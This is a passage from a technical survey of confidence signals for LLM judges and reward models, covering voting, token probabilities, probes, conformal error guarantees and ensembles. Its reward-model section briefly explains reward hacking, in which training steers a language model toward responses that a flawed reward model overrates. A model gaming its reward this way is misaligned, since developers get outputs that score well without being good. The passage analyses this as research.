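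Neither judge was good enough to automate much of this work. With errors limited to 10% of accepted verdicts, SCOPE accepted 14% of the 7B judge's verdicts and 20% of the 14B judge's, so people or a stronger model would have to decide the rest.

### An odd result for self-consistency

Badshah and colleagues also tested ordinary self-consistency, with five samples at temperature 0.7. They report that majority voting was 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than BPE, although the gain was only 3.5 points for the 14B judge on RewardBench. Yet agreement among the samples ranked errors no better than chance in five of six cases, and its AUROC in the sixth was 0.501. For the 7B judge on MT-Bench, accuracy was 84.3% but AUROC was 0.413, so unanimous votes must have been wrong more often than split ones. With 2,000 pairs, chance can't explain an AUROC that far below 0.5.

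A one-token judge running the same prompt could not have produced this accuracy. The 7B judge had a single-order accuracy of 73.1% on MT-Bench and an ECE of 0.239. If it was overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 0.97, so the less probable letter had an average probability of 0.03. A majority of five samples picks the less probable letter no more often than a single sample does, so voting could have changed at most 3% of the verdicts. Even if every change corrected an error, accuracy would have reached only about 76%.

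The votes were also too spread out. The ECE was 0.241, but overconfidence can contribute at most 0.157, the share of wrong verdicts. At least 0.084 must therefore come from verdicts whose agreement was lower than their accuracy. Only split votes can be underconfident, by at most 0.4 each, so at least 21% of the votes were split. If the less probable letter had an average probability of 0.03, at most 15% would be split.

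The most likely explanation is that the sampled runs used a different prompt, perhaps one that let the judge reason first. Badshah and colleagues show the prompts for the direct, verbalized and simulated-annotator runs but not for the sampled runs. Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They compared ten votes at temperature 0.7 with token probability on JudgeBench, which has 350 hard pairs, each with one objectively correct answer. Their prompts asked the judge for its verdict before its explanation.

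| Judge | Accuracy, ten votes | Accuracy, one run | ECE, ten votes | ECE, token probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 63.4% | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 50.9% | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.9% | 43.4% | 0.543 | 0.535 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85.4% | 78.3% | 0.072 | 0.068 |

Voting raised accuracy substantially for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, but changed it little for the other judges. Across all eight judges that had both signals, the two ECEs differed by at most 0.043. The binomial relation predicts this for judges that give their verdict first.

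GPT-4.1-nano was right on 28% of pairs and Mistral-Nemo on about 20%, both below the 50% expected from guessing, and the paper doesn't explain why. The scoring may have counted a pair as correct only if the judge chose the right answer in both orders, which would lower accuracy and inflate ECE. Tian and colleagues apparently scored both signals the same way, so the comparison between the signals is more reliable than the ECE values.

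Reasoning could explain the extra accuracy and the split votes in SCOPE's test, but not an AUROC below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Agreement was a weak signal in Ding's audit and in Hu's moderation tests, but in both, wrong judgments still tended to have lower agreement than correct ones. SCOPE's low AUROC could come from a mistake in matching votes to pairs or in scoring them. Without the prompt and the individual votes, the AUROC is weak evidence against agreement, and the accuracy gain is equally weak evidence for it.

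### Three levels of agreement and the choice of threshold

Five votes give only three levels of agreement, so an operator can accept every verdict, only those with at least four matching votes, or only unanimous ones. If unanimous verdicts are wrong 12% of the time and the limit is 10%, the operator has to reject them all, because the vote count can't separate the better ones from the worse ones. A continuous score allows a stricter threshold.

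Badshah and colleagues compared SCOPE with the selection procedure from *Trust or Escalate*, using simulated annotators' votes for the latter. With a limit of 10% errors on MT-Bench, the shares of verdicts accepted were:

| Judge | Trust or Escalate with five votes | SCOPE with BPE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 23% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 20% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 54% |

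They attribute the low figures to the three levels, since in practice the test could accept only the unanimous block. The procedure probably accepted either the whole block or nothing, depending on the random calibration set. Simulated annotators had an ECE of 0.174 with the 7B judge. If their accuracy was near 73%, mean agreement was about 0.90, so at least half of the votes must have been unanimous. An average of 23% accepted would then mean that the procedure accepted the whole block for fewer than half of the calibration sets and nothing for the rest.

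The comparison changes the statistical test as well as the signal. SCOPE's rule, described earlier, requires the observed number of errors to be at least one below the limit. *Trust or Escalate* instead computes a Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest true error rate that would still produce so few errors with a probability of at least $\delta$. It starts from the strictest threshold and loosens it until this bound exceeds the limit. With a limit of 10% and $\delta=0.10$, the two rules allow the following:

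| | SCOPE | Trust or Escalate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors allowed among 200 accepted calibration verdicts | 19 | 14 |
| Accepted verdicts needed if none are wrong | 10 | 22 |

Some of the difference in coverage must therefore come from the stricter test. Running BPE with the Clopper–Pearson bound, or the votes with SCOPE's rule, would have separated the two causes, but the paper doesn't report either.

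The coarse levels are also not part of the original method. In *Trust or Escalate*, simulated annotators average the five label probabilities instead of counting votes, which gives a continuous score. In that form they beat single-order probability, whereas in the SCOPE comparison they lost to it. These are the original results on AlpacaEval, a set of human preferences between chat responses:

| Judge | Accuracy, single → simulated | AUROC, single → simulated | ECE, single → simulated |
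|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 72.4% → 73.4% | 0.642 → 0.723 | 0.217 → 0.095 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64.4% → 69.4% | 0.581 → 0.632 | 0.293 → 0.058 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8% → 68.4% | 0.457 → 0.632 | 0.374 → 0.075 |

The papers use different judges and data, so averaging may not explain the whole reversal. But that explanation still fits the other comparisons, in which keeping the votes but not the probabilities made ranking worse.

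### What the error guarantee covers

SCOPE's 10% limit applies to the error rate averaged over possible calibration sets, so an operator who calibrates once may get a higher error rate. In the test on safety pairs, the 7B judge's error rate averaged 9.5% over 1,000 random splits, with a standard deviation of 3.9 percentage points, although part of that spread comes from the small number of accepted test verdicts. *Trust or Escalate* instead guarantees that the limit holds for at least a share $1-\delta$ of calibration sets.

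Li and colleagues found that, with few labels, it matters whether a confidence threshold is set by observed accuracy or by a lower confidence bound on accuracy. They had Jev pass its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 and chose the threshold from about 100 labelled pairs. Using observed accuracy left a 45% risk of losing more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with GPT-6 alone. Using the lower bound reduced that risk to about 5%.

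Badshah and colleagues assume only that calibration and test pairs are exchangeable, which isn't enough to prove their error limit. Suppose 12% of a judge's verdicts are wrong at every confidence level. Then 12% of the accepted verdicts will be wrong, whatever the threshold. But with probability $0.88^{10}\approx 0.28$, the ten most confident calibration verdicts will all be right, and SCOPE's rule will then accept some verdicts under a 10% limit.

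The proof wrongly treats the new pair as interchangeable with the calibration pairs after the threshold has been chosen. The threshold was chosen because it worked on the calibration pairs, without using the new pair. Standard conformal risk control, the theory behind SCOPE, avoids this problem because its loss can only fall as the threshold gets stricter. Here the loss can rise or fall, because a stricter threshold may remove a correct verdict or a wrong one.

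*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) analyses this accept-or-abstain case and proves a limit with an extra error term. The term depends on how far the threshold moves through the ranked verdicts when one labelled item is removed, and it is usually small if confidence ranks errors well. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) finds that risk control also works for a fixed grid of thresholds if the calibration set is large relative to the grid. Three levels of agreement make a very small grid, which makes the error rate easier to control but reduces coverage.

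In practice, SCOPE stayed close to its target with 1,000 labelled pairs, averaging error rates of 9.7% to 9.9% on the three main benchmarks. With only 50 pairs, the error rates were lower because the rule accepted fewer verdicts. When a signal ranks well, as BPE does on these benchmarks, the guarantee is therefore more dependable than the theorem implies for signals in general.

Its usefulness also depends on the labels. When Badshah and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, coverage for Llama 3.1 70B on MT-Bench fell from 55% to 2%. This drop is unavoidable, because even a perfect judge would appear wrong 10% of the time. Human raters often disagree about safety, so an operator may have to collect several labels per pair to meet a limit this strict.

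### The case for agreement

Agreement needs only the verdicts, so it works with judges whose providers hide the logits. BPE doesn't work with these judges, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), a later method with a Clopper–Pearson guarantee, also leaves them to future work. An operator who sees only the verdicts loses less than the results for simulated annotators suggest. Across the four judges and three main benchmarks, swap-and-vote, which takes two calls, had an AUROC only 0.02 below single-order probability on average. However, it gives only two confidence levels, so it can flag order-sensitive verdicts but can't rank the consistent ones.

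Combining runs can also improve the verdicts. Judging each pair in both orders raised accuracy by up to 5 percentage points in the main SCOPE tests. In *Trust or Escalate*, simulated annotators raised accuracy by 3.5 to 6.6 points for the two weaker judges and by 1.0 to 2.8 points for GPT-4-turbo. Those gains came from averaging probabilities, so they are more direct evidence for varying the prompt than for counting votes.

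When *Trust or Escalate* repeated the GPT-4-turbo test with random preference labels on the worked examples, part of the benefit remained on AlpacaEval. AUROC was 0.642 without examples, 0.705 with random labels and 0.723 with real labels. On a set of summaries, the figures were 0.731, 0.734 and 0.755, so nearly all of the gain in ranking there came from the real labels. Adding more simulated annotators helped little. In a test on Chatbot Arena with a target of 85% agreement with people, going from one set of examples to five raised the share of accepted verdicts from 60.9% to 63.2% and more than quadrupled the cost.

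## Judges that reason before giving a verdict

When a judge reasons before giving a verdict, the verdict's token probability reflects how well the verdict fits the reasoning the judge happened to write, while agreement across repeated runs also reflects how much that reasoning varies. Several studies have measured how much uncertainty the token probability misses, but the evidence that resampling captures it is mixed.

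### How reasoning narrows the scores

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-4o and three open judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters on human preferences between two responses. In one setting, the judge scored each response separately from 1 to 9, and the higher score won. The researchers compared using the most probable score (the mode) with using the average of all scores weighted by their probabilities (the mean), as G-Eval does. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons, which covered this setting and others where the judge scored both responses in one prompt or chose between them directly.

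When the judge scores each response separately, most of the mean's advantage over the mode comes from ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both responses on 17% of RewardBench pairs, and a tie counts as half right. The mean chose the better response in 72% of these cases. This adds about 3.7 percentage points (0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50)), nearly all of the difference between the mode's accuracy of 84.0% and the mean's 88.0%. The less probable scores therefore contain useful information about which response is better.

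Reasoning removes much of this information. The table gives the average standard deviation of the judge's distribution on RewardBench, with verdicts rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Judge and task | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, separate scores | 0.103 | 0.039 |
| GPT-4o, direct choice | 0.065 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, separate scores | 0.101 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, direct choice | 0.318 | 0.215 |

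On the original scale, GPT-4o's spread fell from 0.82 points to 0.31. For a choice between two labels, a standard deviation of 0.002 corresponds to a probability of 0.999996 for one of them. Each judge wrote only one reasoning trace per prompt, at temperature 0, so these figures don't include the variation between traces that resampling could reveal.

With mean scoring, judges did better without reasoning in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used scores. When judges scored responses separately on RewardBench, removing the reasoning raised average accuracy by 6.5 percentage points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode. This fits the explanation that reasoning lowers accuracy by narrowing the score distribution, because the mode does not depend on the spread.

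Direct choices were different, as the results for RewardBench's safety pairs show. All of them use the mean.

| Judge | Separate scores, with → without reasoning | Direct choice, with → without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.3% → 89.7% | 88.5% → 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.0% → 80.8% | 78.1% → 72.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 79.9% → 79.6% | 73.1% → 67.7% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 65.7% → 76.6% | 74.2% → 55.5% |

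The three small judges were less accurate when they chose directly, without reasoning first, so an operator who removed the reasoning to get a more informative probability would also get worse verdicts. When these judges did reason, they wrote only a brief explanation, and all three are older than today's reasoning models.

### When the verdict token copies the reasoning

*Cherry-pick Override* tested whether token probability can show that a judge nearly chose another label. Its judges compare a claim with evidence and return one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, conflicting or insufficient evidence. The paper focuses on one error, a one-sided verdict ("supported" or "refuted") on a claim that the benchmark labels "conflicting". If the judge gave "conflicting" a substantial probability in these cases, an operator could use that probability to find the errors.

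The first attempt to measure this required the judge to answer with a single letter. The most probable alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation marks and fragments of text. The letters for the other three verdicts had log probabilities between −24 and −30, or less than one in ten billion each. The letter also wasn't always the first token. For both reasons, the measurement gave little information about the choice between verdicts.

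The second attempt used the study's normal prompt, in which the judge fills in a reasoning field and then a verdict field. Here the verdict words were the real alternatives, but every chosen verdict in 279 responses from gpt-oss-120b had a probability of at least 0.99998. In the 57 responses with the error of interest, "conflicting" was never among the 20 most probable tokens. According to the paper, the judge had already settled on a verdict in its reasoning, and the verdict token repeated it. A negligible probability for "conflicting" is therefore not evidence that the judge never considered it.

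Other tests suggest that judges often had the relevant information. In one, gpt-oss-120b listed the evidence on each side, then gave a verdict with that list in its prompt. It still gave one-sided verdicts on 58 conflicting claims, and for 27 of them its list included evidence against the verdict. In another, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 saw the evidence again in a new conversation and were asked whether it pointed both ways. Among the conflicting claims on which they had given one-sided verdicts, Terra answered yes for 29 of 44 and Sonnet for 28 of 45. Where a one-sided verdict was correct, they answered yes for only 7.5% and 11.6% of claims, respectively. A second question can thus provide a warning, although the study has no token probabilities from these two judges for comparison. The benchmark's labels are also uncertain. When two people reviewed 20 claims, there were none that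 both considered conflicting.

The study also shows that a verdict can be unstable despite a token probability near 1. When gpt-oss-120b was run through two hosting services with the same prompt at temperature 0, its verdicts differed on 62 of 279 claims (22%). Taken at face value, the token probability of at least 0.99998 would imply almost no differences. The services may have run the model differently, so this isn't a clean test of resampling, but it supports running a reasoning judge more than once.

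### Ranking verdicts by probabilities near 1

In Hu's moderation tests, token probabilities very close to 1 still ranked verdicts usefully. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) tested whether this is also true when the judge reasons in writing first. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, checked claims against source documents and wrote an analysis before answering yes or no. On three public benchmarks, at least 99% of the verdict probabilities were above 0.999. The probabilities had an AUROC of 0.371 on news summaries, 0.523 on general claims and 0.511 on scientific claims.

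Qi and colleagues attribute these results to a lack of variation in the probabilities. That can't fully explain the AUROC of 0.371 on news summaries, because a constant score would have an AUROC of 0.5. Wrong verdicts on the summaries tended to have slightly higher probabilities than correct ones. Three Qwen3.5 judges had the same problem, with AUROCs between 0.32 and 0.49.

The token probability was much more useful on the researchers' internal data, where the same judge checked text about jobs and candidates. Its AUROC ranged from 0.602 to 0.995 across seven criteria, although some of the highest values came from criteria with only a handful of errors. The token probability can therefore still be useful for ranking verdicts when the judge writes out its reasoning first, but an operator needs labelled verdicts from the actual task to find out whether it is.

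Resampling ranked the verdicts on the public benchmarks somewhat better. Agreement-based confidence from five reasoning paths had an AUROC of 0.652 on 500 news summaries and 0.582 on 500 general claims. Using a single trace, Qi and colleagues reached 0.667 on the same summaries and 0.737 on the same claims. Their method measures what share of the reasoning steps support the final verdict, how evenly the individual findings are split, and whether quotations appear in the source. A logistic regression combines these measures with simple features such as length and the number of hedging words. Unlike agreement, the method needs labelled verdicts for training, but it uses one call instead of five.

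### Signals inside the model

The judge's internal activations can also contain information that is missing from the verdict token. Gulati and Wunder compared activations and verdict tokens in three open models that solved maths problems and then judged their own solutions. When judging, the models answered yes or no without writing any further reasoning, so the experiment measures what is missing from the verdict token even before written reasoning narrows the token's distribution.

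The researchers trained a probe, here a small neural network, to predict whether a solution was correct. Its inputs were activations from 32 attention heads, recorded just before the verdict. They then used either the probe or the renormalised probability of "yes" to choose the 5% of solutions that a person would review. The last column gives the largest share of errors that any signal could catch when only 5% of solutions are reviewed.

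| Model and dataset | Solutions wrong | Errors caught, token probability | Errors caught, probe | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, GSM8K | 6.1% | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K | 8.1% | 30.8% | 40.2% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 17.8% | 12.0% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Gemma 3 12B, MATH | 18.4% | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH | 27.0% | 15.7% | 17.0% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 49.4% | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10% |

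The probe caught more errors than the token probability in every row. Its advantage was smaller on MATH, the harder set of problems, partly because so few solutions could be reviewed. When half the solutions are wrong, reviewing 5% of all solutions can catch at most about a tenth of the errors. In the last row, nearly every solution the probe selected was wrong, compared with about 79% of those the token probability selected.

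The token probability still ranked errors fairly well, with AUROCs from 0.696 to 0.873, although 68% to 96% of its values were within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Reducing it to a yes or no lowered the AUROC to between 0.522 and 0.703.

Unlike the token probability, the probe requires access to the model's activations and thousands of labelled solutions. When Gulati and Wunder trained it on one dataset and tested it on the other, its AUROC was lower than the token probability's in five of six cases. The numerical precision and the length limit changed along with the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show which change lowered the probe's AUROC.

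In *Calibrating LLM Judges*, Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on the last-token activations of judges that write reasoning. They compared the probes with verbalized confidence and with agreement over ten runs at temperature 0.7. The table gives ECE for two of their judges.

| Judge and benchmark | Verbalized confidence | Agreement | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, human preferences | 0.121 | 0.223 | 0.047 |
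| Qwen 32B, human preferences | 0.194 | 0.065 | 0.077 |
| Llama 70B, JudgeBench | 0.145 | 0.224 | 0.077 |
| Qwen 32B, JudgeBench | 0.107 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Llama 70B, RewardBench | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.067 |
| Qwen 32B, RewardBench | 0.027 | 0.035 | 0.106 |

The probes' training data came from the same source as the human preferences in the first two rows, but not from JudgeBench or RewardBench. The probe did worst on RewardBench, where the judges are usually right, so the probe's cautious estimates were too low. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also found that, for factual questions, a probe applied where the reasoning ends and the answer begins was far better calibrated than reasoning models' stated confidence.

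Agreement was well calibrated for Qwen on human preferences but not on JudgeBench, and poorly calibrated for Llama on both. On JudgeBench, agreement was too low for the Qwen judge and too high for a fine-tuned Llama judge, so no single correction would suit both. The difference may not be due to model family, because the Llama judges named the better response while the Qwen judges scored each response. Radharapu and colleagues didn't measure token probability, so their results don't show whether agreement would have been a better confidence signal.

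### Fitting a model to the votes

Majority voting ignores how closely repeated runs agree, so a 7–5 vote and an 11–1 vote give the same verdict. In *Distribution-Calibrated Inference Time Compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues (2025) instead fit a small statistical model to the vote counts. Their reasoning judges compare two responses and may call a tie. Half the runs show the responses in one order, and half show them in reverse.

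Let $c_A$, $c_B$ and $c_0$ be the votes for response A, response B and a tie, out of $n$ runs. The method first computes how strongly the votes favour A and how common ties are:

$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{c_A+1}{c_B+1},\qquad t=\ln\frac{c_0+1}{n+1}$$

It then converts these to probabilities:

$$p(A)=\frac{e^{\beta s}}{Z},\qquad p(B)=\frac{e^{-\beta s}}{Z},\qquad p(\text{tie})=\frac{e^{\eta_0+\gamma t}}{Z}$$

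Here $Z$ makes the three probabilities add up to 1, and labelled examples determine the numbers $\beta$, $\eta_0$ and $\gamma$. The researchers count choosing the wrong response as an error of 2 and confusing a tie with a preference as an error of 1. Choosing a response if its probability is above one half, and otherwise calling a tie, then gives the lowest expected error.

Suppose $\beta=1.5$, $\eta_0=2$ and $\gamma=0.5$ (values picked by hand), and none of 12 runs returns a tie. A 7–5 vote for A gives probabilities of 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.50 for a tie, so the verdict is a tie. An 11–1 vote gives A a probability of 0.62, so A wins.

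The researchers compared the method with majority voting on 1,000 response pairs per task from RewardBench 2, using 5% of the pairs for fitting. Some pairs contain one good and one bad response. In the others, both responses are good or both are bad, so the correct verdict is a tie. The table gives accuracy on the safety pairs.

| Judge | Majority, 4 runs | Majority, 12 runs | Fitted model, 4 runs | Fitted model, 12 runs |
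|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.0% | 63.0% | 69.1% | 72.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.8% | 71.0% | 75.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 68.8% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 75.8% |

With 12 runs, the fitted model gained 5 to 9 percentage points over majority voting. It also improved with more runs, while majority voting got slightly worse. Weighting each vote by the probability of the run's text didn't help; Gemini's accuracy with this method was 62.9% at 12 runs. Dadkhahi and colleagues explain that the verdict is almost certain once the reasoning has been written, and that the reasoning traces have similar probabilities, so neither probability adds much information to the votes.

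Much of the benefit probably comes from handling ties better. On translation pairs that human raters had called ties, small changes to the prompt moved Gemini's tie rate from 12.4% to 37.6%. Unlike majority voting, a fitted model can adjust for a judge that calls too few ties. The fitted model also has the advantage of labelled examples, which majority voting doesn't use. In the two tasks that the paper shows in detail, it needed only 20 examples to beat majority voting, and improvement largely stopped after 60 to 80.

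This method would not make a two-way judge more accurate. If the only labels are "safe" and "unsafe", the tie term disappears and the odds become

$$\frac{p(\text{unsafe})}{p(\text{safe})}=\left(\frac{c_{\text{unsafe}}+1}{c_{\text{safe}}+1}\right)^{\beta}.$$

For any positive $\beta$, the label with more votes still wins, and only the confidence changes. Adding 1 to each count keeps a unanimous vote from giving a confidence of 1, which ordinary temperature scaling can't correct. A 12–0 vote gives a confidence of 0.93 when $\beta=1$ and 0.78 when $\beta=0.5$. Dadkhahi and colleagues report only the accuracy and average error of the decisions, so the calibration of these probabilities remains untested.

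### The grading comparison

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of all three signals. It had seven open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, decide whether students' science answers met a given criterion. It measured agreement across five runs. The table gives average ECE for all seven models and AUROC for the four largest on each dataset.

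| Signal | ECE | AUROC, RiceChem | AUROC, SciEntsBank | AUROC, Beetle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | 0.166 | 0.612 | 0.639 | 0.635 |
| Agreement | 0.229 | 0.563 | 0.550 | 0.539 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.644 | 0.657 | 0.618 |

Agreement had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than verbalized confidence and cost five times as much. It was also the worst signal for ranking the large models' errors on every dataset. Token probability had the highest ECE but was the best signal for ranking errors on two of the three datasets.

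Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues read the token probability at the verdict field of the final answer. Four of the seven models, two gpt-oss models and two Qwen "Thinking" models, reason before answering, so their probability is read after the reasoning. The paper doesn't print its prompts, so readers can't tell whether the other three models wrote an explanation before the verdict field. The averages combine both kinds of model, so they don't show how well the probability ranks errors for the reasoning models alone.

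Agreement did badly because the votes rarely differed. All five runs matched on 89.5% of items, four matched on 6.1%, and three on 4.5%, so mean agreement was about 0.97. Accuracy was about 74%, and this gap of 0.23 accounts for nearly all of agreement's ECE. Histogram binning on labelled grades could remove most of that error but would not improve the ranking. The researchers compared only uncorrected scores, so their ECE results apply mainly to operators without labelled grades.

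Sampling at temperatures of 0.6 to 0.7, with top-p values as low as 0.8, may have made the votes more uniform. Agreement might have been a better confidence signal with unrestricted sampling at temperature 1.

With these settings, agreement was almost useless for automating grades. When the researchers limited errors to 10% of accepted grades, they could accept an average of 31% of the large models' SciEntsBank grades using verbalized confidence, 20% using token probability and 0.4% using agreement. In most cases, even unanimous votes must have been wrong more than 10% of the time.

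## Reward models: votes, verdict probabilities and ensembles

A reward model scores a language model's responses, and training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring responses. Developers usually fit the reward model to pairs of responses that people have ranked. Under the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is the sigmoid of the difference in scores, $\sigma(r(y_1)-r(y_2))$. A guard model's unsafe score is likewise the sigmoid of a difference between logits.

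Confidence matters more here than in moderation, because training steers the language model toward the reward model's mistakes. Suppose one response in a thousand is bad but gets the highest possible score. A judge that grades ordinary responses makes this error about once in a thousand items. If a developer instead samples 64 responses and keeps the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n, they keep a bad response about 6% of the time ($1-0.999^{64}$). With 1,000 samples, this rises to 63%. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scored well, so it can make such responses common, a problem researchers call reward hacking. A confidence signal would help if it were low on these responses, because the developer could then discount their scores.

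### Turning a verdict into a reward

Conventional reward models output a number from an extra layer and write nothing. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, instead trained a language model to answer whether a solution $y$ to a problem $x$ is correct, and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward:

$$r(x,y)=p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y)$$

They also trained a version that writes a critique $z$ before answering. Its reward is the average probability over $K$ sampled critiques:

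$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,z_i)$$

This method averages probabilities, although Zhang and colleagues call it majority voting. Averaging probabilities never has a higher variance than counting votes. In one example, a solution to a maths problem overlooked the word "each". A conventional reward model gave it 0.999, while the average over critiques was 0.0015. The version without critiques did about as well as conventional reward models or slightly better, so most of the improvement came from the critiques.

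DeepSeek's generalist reward model uses written scores and needs no token probabilities. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained it to write its own criteria for each query, then a critique, then a score from 1 to 10 for each response. Over $k$ samples, response $i$ receives the sum of its scores:

$$S_i^*=\sum_{j=1}^{k}S_{i,j}$$

A response that scores 7, 8 and 7 across three samples beats one that scores 7 each time, by a total of 22 to 21, although a single sample would often have tied them. The researchers shuffle the responses before each sample to reduce position bias.

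*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines token probabilities with repeated sampling. Its verifier, Gemini 2.5 Flash, compares two attempts at a computing task and scores each on a 20-level scale. The method weights the possible scores by their token probabilities, as G-Eval does, then averages the result over repeated runs.

### What extra samples gained

The table gives accuracy at picking the better response. The last row comes from a different benchmark, so its accuracy isn't comparable with the others.

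| Reward model and signal | Fewer samples | More samples | Points per extra sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, summed scores | 67.9% (1) | 70.6% (8) | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek, summed scores | 70.6% (8) | 71.0% (32) | 0.02 |
| Ordinary judge, votes | 67.0% (1) | 67.6% (8) | 0.09 |
| Ordinary judge, votes weighted by token probability | 67.0% (1) | 68.1% (8) | 0.16 |
| Kwok and colleagues, expected score | 74.7% (1) | 77.5% (16) | 0.19 |

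The first three comparisons with one sample overstate the benefit of repetition, because Liu and colleagues drew the samples at a temperature of 0.5, and random sampling lowered accuracy. A single run that always took the most probable token scored 69.9% with DeepSeek's model and 67.8% with the ordinary judge. Compared with that run, 32 samples added 1.1 points for DeepSeek's model, and eight votes added nothing for the judge.

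Filtering critiques helped more than sampling more of them. Liu and colleagues trained a second reward model to recognise good critiques and summed the scores from only the better-rated half. With this filter, eight samples reached 72.0%, compared with 71.0% for 32 unfiltered samples. A different reward model, which writes a critique but takes its score from an extra layer, gained only 0.3 points from eight samples. Its scores hardly changed between samples, even though its critiques varied a lot.

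Kwok and colleagues compared their expected score with a judge that reports only its most probable score. The judge tied on 26.7% of pairs with one run and on 5.5% with 16. A single run with the expected score was about as accurate as the judge with 16. On one pair, which they evaluated 100 times, the results were:

| Score | Right attempt ahead | Tie | Wrong attempt ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable score, 5 levels | 12 | 88 | 0 |
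| Expected score, 5 levels | 69 | 0 | 31 |
| Expected score, 20 levels | 77 | 0 | 23 |

If ties count as half, the most probable score was right 56% of the time, so the expected score was better for choosing an attempt. However, the most probable score never ranked the wrong attempt higher, so it would have been the safer signal on this pair for an operator who can send ties to a person.

Averaging more runs can't remove the verifier's bias, so Kwok and colleagues also had it score each attempt separately on whether the attempt met the requirements, produced the right output and avoided errors. The individual criteria gave 75.2% to 76.4%, and averaging the three scores gave 78.3%.

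A good reward signal may still add little to a system that already votes. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, trained a verifier to judge whether a translation from English into formal logic was equivalent to a reference. Its probability of "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.961, compared with 0.863 for a vote over five samples. The verifier, unlike the vote, was trained on thousands of labelled translations, so the gap reflects labels as well as the type of signal. In a system that solves reasoning problems, voting over five translations and using the verifier together raised accuracy from 65.5% to 76.8%. Voting accounted for 9.3 points of that gain and the verifier for about 2.

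### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several separately trained reward models. This resembles bootstrap agreement, but developers usually vary the random seed instead of redrawing the preference data. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested ensembles of five members with several ways of combining the scores. In the made-up scores below, the members agree about response A, one member badly overrates response B, and all five overrate response C.

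| | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' scores | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 4.0, 0.5, 0.4, 0.6, 0.5 | 4.0 from all five |
| Mean | 1.0 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Median | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Minimum (worst case) | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.94 | −0.20 | 4.0 |

The mean prefers B to A, while the other three rules correct the single member's error. None of them corrects the shared error on C.

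These rules need scores on a common scale, which the Bradley–Terry model doesn't provide. It depends only on score gaps, so adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. If one member scores two responses 5 and 4 and another scores them 1 and 0, their predictions are identical, but the minimum always comes from the second. Eisenstein and colleagues kept each pair's scores centred near zero by adding a small penalty on $(r(y^+)+r(y^-))^2$ during training, where $y^+$ and $y^-$ are the preferred and rejected responses.

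To separate variation due to pretraining from variation due to fine-tuning, they pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. Each pretraining run also used a different sample of text. The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time on both summaries and dialogue.

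For summaries of Reddit posts, the researchers used the 3-billion-parameter reward models to choose the best of several candidates. They then measured how often the chosen summary beat one from the original model:

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five with the same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Mean of five with different pretraining | 90% |

Different pretraining therefore added more than different fine-tuning. The rule for combining scores mattered little, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was worse overall. A larger reward model trained on the same preferences judged these wins, so it may have had some of the same errors. With a separate model, PaLM 2, as the evaluator, the ensembles still did better, but this evaluation revealed more reward hacking after reinforcement learning.

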